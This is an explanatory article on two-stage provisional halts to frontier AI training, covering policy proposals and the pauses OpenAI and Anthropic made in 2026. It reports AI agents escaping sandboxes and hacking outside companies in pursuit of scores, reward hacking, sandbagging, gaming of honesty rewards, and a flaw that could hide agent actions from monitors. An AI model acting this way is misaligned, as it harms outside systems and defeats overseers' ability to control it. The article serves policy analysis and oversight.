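# Provisional halts to AI training: pausing on preliminary evidence, then confirming or lifting

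## What a two-stage halt is

A two-stage halt to the training of a powerful AI model begins with a short pause on early signs of danger and becomes a lasting stop if a fuller check confirms them. In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tested an unfinished model called Astra for a few days and concluded that it could not rule out a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet a new, stricter set of security rules, and kept testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September further tests had confirmed the ability, and a large training run that the company had held back was running again under tighter safeguards.

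### The parts of the design

A *trigger* is a finding, specified in advance, that obliges someone to pause or halt training. It starts a *provisional pause*, a short stop or restriction that has an end date and rests on *preliminary evidence*, meaning early or ambiguous results that suggest danger without establishing it. During the pause, reviewers gather better evidence. This *review* must end in a decision by a set date, the *review deadline*. If the reviewers uphold the finding, the pause becomes a *confirmed halt*, a lasting stop. If they find that the run was not dangerous in the way people feared, the pause was a *false alarm* and training resumes.

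Astra's case fits neither ending exactly. Tests confirmed the finding, but training resumed because OpenAI had by then changed the conditions that made the work risky. Reviewers who looked only at the danger would have kept Astra stopped, so a review may need to settle both whether the danger is real and whether the safeguards now cover it.

The remaining part, which is easy to leave out, is the *default outcome*: whether the pause lapses or continues if the deadline passes without a decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule of this kind on a very small scale, for the automated monitors that watch the company's models at work. When a monitor raises its most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false positive. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, so the default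 is to stop. For the August pause as a whole, OpenAI announced no deadline or default, and it judged its own model, so the pause resembles a two-stage halt but lacks some of its parts.

### What the pause stops, and what sets it off

The halt applies to a *frontier training run*, the computation that produces or improves one of the most capable AI models of its time. Such runs have two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. The model takes no actions at this stage, so the main worry is what it will be able to do later. In the *reinforcement learning (RL) stage*, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and is rewarded for doing them well. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward.

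RL is riskier while it is going on. To practise the tasks, the model often has to run code and use tools, some of which may reach the internet. It may also learn to collect the reward without doing what its developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, in pursuit of a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. This happened during a test, not a training run, but RL can also involve a model using tools to pursue a score. OpenAI then paused RL for two weeks.

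Developers run *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. They compare the results with a *capability threshold*, a level of ability, written down beforehand, at which stronger precautions become necessary. OpenAI keeps its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, with no human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

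A single test score is not enough to establish what a model can do. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Because the flaws were already known, the model might have seen the answers in its training data, a problem testers call contamination. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again far outperformed the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The early result held up in this case, but if the perfect score had come from memory, stopping work because of it would have been a mistake. Early tests can also underestimate a model, for instance when testers give it poor tools or too little time.

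A kitchen smoke detector can raise a false alarm over burnt toast or miss a wire smouldering inside the wall. Making it more sensitive reduces misses but causes more false alarms. How sensitive the owner should make it depends on what happens when it sounds. If everybody steps outside for ten minutes while someone checks the kitchen, frequent false alarms are tolerable. If the building closes for a year, the owner will want a detector that almost never sounds.

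A one-stage halt has one bar of proof and one consequence, a long stop, so whoever sets the bar must choose between acting early on weak evidence and acting late on strong evidence. If the bar is low, developers lose months over harmless runs, and if it is high, the stop may come after the model has finished training or been stolen. A two-stage halt has a low bar for a short pause and a high bar for a lasting stop. The central dispute about the design is whether the pause is short enough to justify the low bar, and the answer depends heavily on the pause staying short in practice.

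### Where the idea comes from

Public health, trade and environmental law have long used provisional measures that stand until a fuller inquiry. Early proposals for AI were simpler. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on all laboratories to pause training for six months, regardless of any test results. The appeal drew tens of thousands of signatures but, according to an essay in Lawfare, "changed nothing". No laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

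Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (September 2023) tied the stop to test results instead. Both were then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Their scheme works as follows.

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses all further training of it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and holds back related research.
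3. Other developers hear of the failure, from the developer, from a public notice or from a third party, and pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause the developer isolates the model, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
5. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting it higher than the danger threshold that started the pause, so that a model would have to pass a harder and more varied set of tests to get out than it failed to get in.

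They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who holds the power.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks that developers comply | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, third parties or both | Nobody; public pressure and whistleblowers only | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement (a contract) | An auditor | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
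| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing (by law) | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett rank voluntary pausing last because a developer that tests its own models can, deliberately or not, test them in a way that keeps them under the threshold. A contract would bind the parties more tightly, but a developer could still break it and pay the penalty, and an agreement among competitors to stop work might violate antitrust law. For the near term they favour the mutual auditor, though they concede that companies may balk at giving one body so much power over them. Eventually they want a legal requirement, but laws take time, and they worry that companies would lobby to weaken the rules and that regulators might not enforce them.

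They acknowledged that the benefits were plausible but unproven, because nobody had tried the scheme. Three years later, OpenAI's August pause gives a little evidence about voluntary pausing. The company ran the tests, chose what to stop and decided when to start again, though it promised to involve government agencies and outside safety organisations in testing.

Unlike a two-stage halt, the 2023 scheme has no time limit. A pause lasts until someone judges the model safe. The scheme also has a single threshold for starting a pause, and Alaga and Schuett left open where to set it. They wanted it very high, because pausing is so intrusive, but they also wanted it to catch every dangerous model. A provisional pause is one answer, since a stop that ends automatically after a few weeks is less intrusive and can start from a lower threshold. A lower threshold also produces more false alarms, and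 Alaga and Schuett worried that repeated false alarms teach people to ignore the next warning.

### The 2026 calls for a way to pause

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, raised the question again in June 2026 from inside the industry. It presents evidence that AI is taking over much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's Claude models now write more than 80% of the new code the company adds to its products and systems. Favaro and Clark conclude that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and add that a credible pause "has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

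They had in mind a worldwide pause, in which several well-funded laboratories in several countries would stop under the same conditions and each could check that the others had stopped. Checking is the hard part because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever cheats may take the lead. They write that one laboratory could pause alone immediately, but that this would accomplish much less and mostly change who is in front. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if there were a way to verify a pause and the other leading developers did the same.

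A commentary from the National University of Singapore (NUS) objected that the essay names the three requirements but meets none of them. For example, the essay does not say how much alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, would have to achieve before training could restart. Without exit criteria, the commentary argues, a pause is only a deferral. The objection is fair. Besides a trigger, a lifting condition and an adjudicator, a two-stage halt also needs a rule for what happens if the adjudicator has not reached a decision.

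AI lab employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. The blogger thezvi reprinted it with 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the software developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. The signatories want the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" AI development as AI takes over more of it. They do not ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the aim as tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

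That restraint helps explain the number of signatures, but the letter also sets no trigger or deadline and names no judge. Some signatories disagreed about how far to go. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed while promising to fight any permanent pause and any "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". A sunset rule, which ends a measure on a set date unless someone actively renews it, addresses viemccoy's concern.

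### The rules in December 2026

No international rule in force requires anyone to pause a training run, on preliminary evidence or otherwise. The fullest draft of such a rule is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a complete treaty to hold off AI that far exceeds human ability until people can build it safely. Its drafters accept that the United States would lose its technological lead and that inspections might leak secrets. The treaty would be a standing ban that applies without any finding about a particular model.

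In the United States, the main new commitment is a voluntary accord that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also lists protections against AI systems gaining access they should not have, and a planned ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner,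 Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that day that its scope and enforcement were unclear. The text leaves room for the steps to become law later. An auditor could become the reviewer in a two-stage halt, but none of these promises obliges a company to stop a training run when the auditor finds a problem.

Newsday reported that an executive order from June 2026 gives the government only 30 days to review an AI system, less than some in the industry had expected. A limit on the length of a review is one part of a two-stage halt, but someone would also need the authority to keep the training run stopped during those 30 days. In early September, lawmakers in the New York State Assembly (2026) pressed for more, calling on all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a jointly negotiated "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could check. This was a request, and the lawmakers stressed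 that it was no substitute for government action.

The newest international step came out of Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September. As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Hours later, the White House published a list of outcomes that included a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China confirmed both, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, also listed both in *Urgent* (2026) and reported that the next round of talks is set for November.

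US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before their release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the talks were still due, and neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. If the channel works, one country could use it to tell the other that a model had failed its tests, but the other would be free to carry on training. Alaga and Schuett wanted developers to give each other roughly the same kind of notice.

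## Provisional AI halts so far

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some frontier training in 2026 on their own authority. Governments have also imposed temporary stops, but on access to finished models or the use of personal data in training.

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI began stopping work before it had reached any conclusion about Astra. Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped frontier-model jobs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI reports that it restored a narrower, more secure way of running code fairly quickly. It then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely restart and which needed changes first.

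The two-week pause in RL covered the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. During the pause, staff attacked the company's own research environments to find weak points and extended the monitoring of models there. OpenAI gave no start date, but on 18 August it described the two weeks as past, so the pause must have begun by 4 August. The company reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, so that finding can't have started the pause, though early signs from the model may have contributed.

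Other evidence points to an earlier start. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that same week that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article by 杨 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a fuller account of the motive. In it, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that no single event had decided the matter. The company had repeatedly observed abilities growing faster than its researchers expected and models showing varying degrees of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what their developers intend.

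The restrictions on Astra had a more specific basis. Tests showed large advances in cybersecurity and in agentic coding, which is programming that a model carries out over many steps by itself, and the results left OpenAI unable to rule out the Critical level. The company also drew on expert assessments. Fortune (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model that reached that level, and that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk. The second claim is stronger than OpenAI's own wording, since on 18 August the company was still writing that Astra "may" have the ability. OpenAI had acted on weaker evidence than the threshold describes, as a provisional pause is meant to allow.

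No government agency took part in the decision. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

The halt covered only the Astra jobs that did not meet OpenAI's stricter requirements. These included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Jobs that met the requirements continued, while a significant number of others were still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first, so the research most likely to help with the review restarted first.

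Separately, the company held back its largest planned frontier RL run. It wanted to train on a smaller scale first, watch how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It did not publish how much evidence would be enough. According to 杨, executives did not estimate how long a delay the new procedures would cause. Mia Glaese, who works on safety and alignment at the company, said it was still far from back to normal.

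By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed the finding and restarted a large paused run, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It wrote many of the safeguards for that restart during the pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was tightening its standards overall as models became more capable. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, acknowledged that some of the new protections went beyond the existing Preparedness Framework, which the company would have to revise. OpenAI therefore had a trigger for Astra before the pause, but had not yet set the standard that Astra jobs had to meet to restart.

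### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's tightest timetable applies to individual jobs, where it aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Its monitors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces. They pass anything suspicious to more capable and more expensive automated investigators, which review the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down.

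If the concern looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, a top-priority alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who then have their own half-hour to clear it or pause the activity. A model could therefore misbehave for about an hour even if everyone met their targets.

This resembles a small two-stage halt, except that the activity continues while staff review it and stops only if they do not clear it. That is reasonable if most alerts are false and an interrupted job is expensive to restart. It is harder to defend for a model that could do serious damage in half an hour.

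In August, Anthropic built a classifier, an automated detector, for its own test environments. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), when the classifier flags an attempt to escape, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and only then alerts a person. Nobody needs to deliberate first because a false alarm loses only one task.

OpenAI requires its monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run a model) of the activity being monitored. Its account of the rule gives no limit on how long an activity can stay paused and no test for resuming it. That may not matter much for a single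 job, since somebody will want it finished and will press for a decision.

It is unclear whether the pause happens automatically. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes an automatic pause if staff cannot resolve the alert in time, whereas OpenAI wrote only that the teams "are expected to pause the activity". In an incident on 20 September, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If the alert was a top-priority one, the run lasted about five times as long as the rule allows.

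### OpenAI's September pause

During a run on 20 September, an internal research model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. It used the gap to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. OpenAI later paused training on its most capable models for the second time in three months.

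News reports differ on the cause of OpenAI's pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, places the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. A reader could easily conclude that those incidents led to the pause. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters story, names only the research model's escape as the cause. The two accounts are compatible, since the Associated Press gives a sequence of events, which seems right, and OpenAI's own incident report links the pause to the escape, as TechSpot notes.

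Reports also differ on the date of the escape. An earlier version of the Reuters story, published by KSL as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, gives 2 September, and the later version gives only "in September". TechSpot's date of 20 September is the better one, and the "2" looks like a typo for "20".

Both Reuters versions give 1 October as the date training resumed. That was about six days after the announcement on 25 September and eleven days after the escape. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, but the company took about five days to stop training, which is awkward for the view that a provisional pause is a fast response.

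The September pause was broader than the one in August, covering training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI also published conditions for restarting, which it had barely done before. It would first validate its fixes and complete further adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to defeat the safeguards. It set no deadline. The company told the Associated Press that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

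The review consisted largely of teams of AI agents trying to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used on the web. An attacker could run their own code on the affected system by sending Brotli malicious data. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have since done so. OpenAI also barred internet access during frontier training. The review found flaws beyond the one exposed by the escape, which is good evidence that the pause was not a false alarm.

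OpenAI decided not to resume training the research model and to start a new run with improvements to alignment. The halt was thus confirmed for the run that had misbehaved and lifted for the others.

Outsiders had less information. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system from earlier in the year. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI gave its account of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

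### Anthropic's pause of risky training environments

Press accounts differ on how many incidents led to Anthropic's pause. Anthropic's post of 31 August lists four. In three, which it had reported on 30 July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported the fourth, a separate case, on 4 August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* ties the pause to the three reported in July, and Nolan ties it to two. Anthropic later disclosed a fifth incident, of the same kind as those reported in July, that dated from January and that it had found in August.

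In the July cases, an outside company had built the test environments and mistakenly left them open to the internet, while the instructions told Claude that it had no access. In the British case, the testers had deliberately given the model, Claude Mythos 5, internet access. None of this happened during training, but Anthropic evidently worried that a model willing to do such things in a test might do them in a training environment with a similar flaw.

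Anthropic stopped three kinds of work on unreleased models:

- It paused cybersecurity evaluations by outside testers until they adopted a set of safety practices.
- It paused its own cybersecurity evaluations briefly.
- It paused the higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a practice task together with its tools and its scoring.

The company told Axios that it paused training environments to give itself time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, the computing environments meant to isolate a model from outside systems. While its evaluations were on hold, it also searched the records of recent tests. Among tests run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources. It found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had exploited, though this had not harmed any outside system.

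Anthropic modified the classifier for use in the training environments, because a model that loses reward whenever the classifier catches it may learn to avoid detection while continuing to misbehave.

By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review and others for an updated classifier. Anthropic did not publish the date the pause began or a deadline for the remaining environments, and it announced the pause only when most of it was over. OpenAI, by contrast, had disclosed the Astra restrictions the day after reaching its conclusion, so other companies and officials could respond while the restrictions were in force.

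The same post describes two earlier interruptions at Anthropic, both closer to ordinary engineering than to an emergency. In February staff noticed odd habits in a model called Mythos Preview during its RL run. It was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer, and it was earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic threw away three days of training, went back to a saved copy from before the habits appeared, changed the environments and continued. Going back to a saved copy loses little training when staff find the problem within days, but would lose much more after two months.

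In April Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from broken tasks to rewards that a model could collect by cheating. Each fixed environment had to pass a new certification before it could return to a training run. The freeze did not halt training, but unlike the August pauses, it had a definite test for readmission.

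Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left faulty environments in use longer than they should have been. The same could happen under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, because people who want a job to continue may use that time to find a reason to dismiss a correct alarm.

Some experimental evidence supports treating the environments as the source of danger. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in, or that its reviewers had found to be open to cheating. It then tested the model in simulations where another AI model imitated the outside systems. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack the simulated companies beyond it. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment used a much higher concentration of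 bad environments than a normal training run would, so it is better evidence that they can cause such behaviour than that they caused the July incidents.

Anthropic had no standing commitment to pause when it halted part of its training. It had once promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios reports that it rolled back that promise in February 2026, six months before the halt. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. That argument may still be right about long unilateral halts, but it is less persuasive about stops of a few weeks that cover only the riskiest environments.

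### The US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a directive restricting access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It withdrew the directive on 30 June. The directive did not stop Anthropic from training those models or any others.

The episode is therefore a precedent for a government briefly restricting a frontier model and then lifting the restriction, but only a loose precedent for halting a training run. A finished model remains intact while officials decide, although its maker loses business and its users lose the service. Halting a run partway through also leaves expensive hardware idle. By the end of August, Anthropic's outside partners had access to Mythos 5, which runs without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and its customers were using Fable 5 with those safeguards.

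### Data-protection orders, 2023 and 2024

Privacy regulators temporarily stopped AI services and AI training well before 2026. They acted on evidence about legal compliance, such as whether a company had a valid basis for using people's data, rather than about what a model could do. They also had the legal power to order an immediate stop and finish investigating later, which nobody has for a dangerous training run.

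At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. It cited a recent data breach, the lack of a legal basis for large-scale collection of personal data to train the model, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in response. In April the Garante published a list of requirements and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet most of them. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after the order, while the wider investigation continued.

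On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to suspend the part of its new privacy policy that allowed it to train generative AI on users' public posts, and threatened a daily fine. It lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to a compliance plan to tell users about the training and make it easier for them to object.

In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to the High Court because the social network X was using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. On 8 August, X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. It made that commitment permanent on 4 September, and the case ended. This is the clearest example of a provisional stop becoming a lasting one, though it covered only those posts and X remained free to train Grok on other material.

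### What the halts have in common

| Halt | Who decided | What stopped | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, RL pause, August 2026 | OpenAI | RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Training resumed with tighter security and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, Astra, from 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Astra jobs below the new security standard; separately, the largest planned RL run | Many jobs still on hold on 18 August; a large held run going again by 1 September | OpenAI confirmed the finding and continued under new safeguards |
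| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI | Training, evaluations and tool use for the most capable models | About six days | Training resumed without internet access; OpenAI abandoned one run |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments; some cybersecurity evaluations | Several weeks | Most RL resumed; some environments still on hold on 31 August |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Access to the models, not training | 18 days | The department withdrew the directive |
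| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Italian regulator | Processing of data from people in Italy; OpenAI then blocked the service | About four weeks | OpenAI met conditions that the regulator had published |
| Meta in Brazil, 2024 | Brazilian regulator | Training on users' public posts | About two months | The regulator accepted a compliance plan |
| X in Ireland, 2024 | X, under pressure from a court case | Training on some Europeans' posts | Four weeks | X made the stop permanent |

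The companies largely improvised their pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down". No company published a deadline for finishing its review. OpenAI stated conditions for restarting after its September pause, but it alone judged whether it had met them. Of all the halts in the table, Italy's came closest to a complete design, with a list of requirements and a date.

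The company pauses were also short, which is somewhat encouraging for the idea of a two-stage halt. But OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly both preparing to go public, and Nolan describes them as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers to a rival. A company in that position has strong reasons to end a pause quickly, more so than a regulator, so the pauses of 2026 may be a poor guide to how long an imposed one would last.

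A more serious limitation is that most of these pauses began after models had already broken into other organisations' systems, or out of their own environment, rather than on preliminary evidence of danger. The extent of the problem was still uncertain. A commentator who posts as Roon welcomed the pauses and hoped that next time companies would act "before there's any absurd loss of control events". Only the Astra restrictions were based on test results from a model that had not caused any incident.

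The early finding about Astra turned out to be right, but it is only one case, and the list contains no company pause that proved to be a false alarm. This may be because the companies chose well, or because they have little reason to publicise false alarms; Anthropic made its announcement only after most of its RL had resumed.

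## Starting the pause: who can order it and what must be shown

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop and how much evidence was enough. A rule for starting a provisional pause limits that choice by specifying who can order the pause and how strong the evidence must be. It may also let a test result start the pause without anyone's approval.

### Automatic and discretionary triggers

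An automatic trigger starts the pause as soon as something measurable happens, such as a test score passing a set level. US stock exchanges, for example, normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. This happened four times in March 2020. No official had to judge whether the panic was justified, so banks could not lobby one to prevent the halt.

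A discretionary trigger leaves the decision to a person or a committee. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) works this way, although it begins with automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that the company chose in advance as a sign that a model may have become dangerous, but passing it does not trigger a halt by itself. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for slower studies, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory trials. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. If this process ends in a finding that the model has reached the Critical threshold, a halt is compulsory.

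Several safety experts outside the company disputed that judgement in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They said the models appeared to have reached the Critical level already, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI did not raise the possibility until 7 August, and then only for Astra. The framework's definition is open to dispute because a model can qualify by carrying out a "novel" attack on a "hardened" target, and the framework gives no measure of either. A cruder rule, such as pausing whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, would have avoided this dispute.

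Discretion also leaves room for commercial pressure. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

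Automatic triggers can be wrong, and developers can game them. An automatic rule would have stopped Astra even if its perfect ExploitBench score had come from memorization. A developer that wants to avoid a pause can train a model to do badly on a known test, or run the test just before the stage of training that would raise the score. The model may also underperform without the developer training it to, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's answer to sandbagging is to find a test method that overcomes it, or else to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities.

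A known trigger can also change behaviour before it is reached. China introduced an automatic halt for its stock markets in January 2016. The mechanism closed trading for the day twice in its first week, and regulators suspended it, partly because investors had rushed to sell before the market shut. A developer whose model is approaching a published score that would trigger a pause has a similar reason to hurry.

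Some triggers come too late for a provisional pause. For example, one of OpenAI's two indicators for Critical self-improvement is met only after a model has produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and has kept up that pace for several months.

In the first stage, either kind of trigger should probably be enough to start the pause. A high test score would stop the run without a vote, and a named official could also stop it if the scores look fine but something else looks wrong. Lobbying could not prevent the automatic pause, and the official could act when a developer or model has gamed the tests. Allowing both triggers would lead to more mistaken pauses.

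### What "cannot rule out" means

OpenAI restricted Astra after concluding only that it could not rule out the Critical level. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the developer has to show that the model isn't dangerous, and ambiguous results count in favour of stopping. If the rule instead requires positive evidence of danger, whoever wants the pause has to provide it.

Anthropic had applied a similar test in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections meant for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. The company could no longer rule out that the model had this ability, though it had not determined that it did, and it called the step precautionary and provisional.

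The standards can lead to very different results. Suppose that 10 of 200 training runs are dangerous, and that a test flags 9 of those 10 but also 19 of the 190 harmless ones, so that about a third of the 28 flagged runs are dangerous. An authority that had to show that danger was more likely than not could stop none of them on the test result alone, whereas under "cannot rule out" it would stop all 28.

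The 172 runs that passed are the harder case, because one of them is dangerous, which gives each run about a 0.6% chance of being that one. If ruling out a danger means getting the chance below 1%, these runs continue. If it means below 0.1%, they all stop too, and the test has made no difference. The phrase "rule out" therefore needs a number, or at least a list of the tests that a developer must pass. OpenAI's framework, for example, treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Taken literally, that would make it impossible to rule out much for a strong model.

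There is still good reason to put the burden of proof on developers, who have the model, the computing power and the staff to test it. Requiring them to prove safety also makes them look for danger, whereas they would benefit from not looking very hard if a regulator had to prove it.

### Laws that allow action before proof

Several bodies of law let an authority act before it has a full case, each with its own conditions. The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary measures covers import restrictions that protect people, animals and plants from pests, disease and contaminated food. Normally a country must base such a restriction on a scientific risk assessment. Article 5.7 allows a provisional measure without one, on four conditions:

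1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The country bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. The country seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment.
4. The country reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A country must meet all four. Japan failed to do so in a dispute with the United States that the WTO's Appellate Body decided in 1999. To keep out the codling moth, Japan required exporters of apples, cherries and other fruit to prove their pest treatment separately for each variety. It defended the rule as provisional. The Appellate Body found that Japan had not looked for evidence on whether the treatment worked differently on different varieties, and had not reviewed the rule within a reasonable time. Four years had passed since the agreement took effect, and the evidence would have been fairly easy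 to collect.

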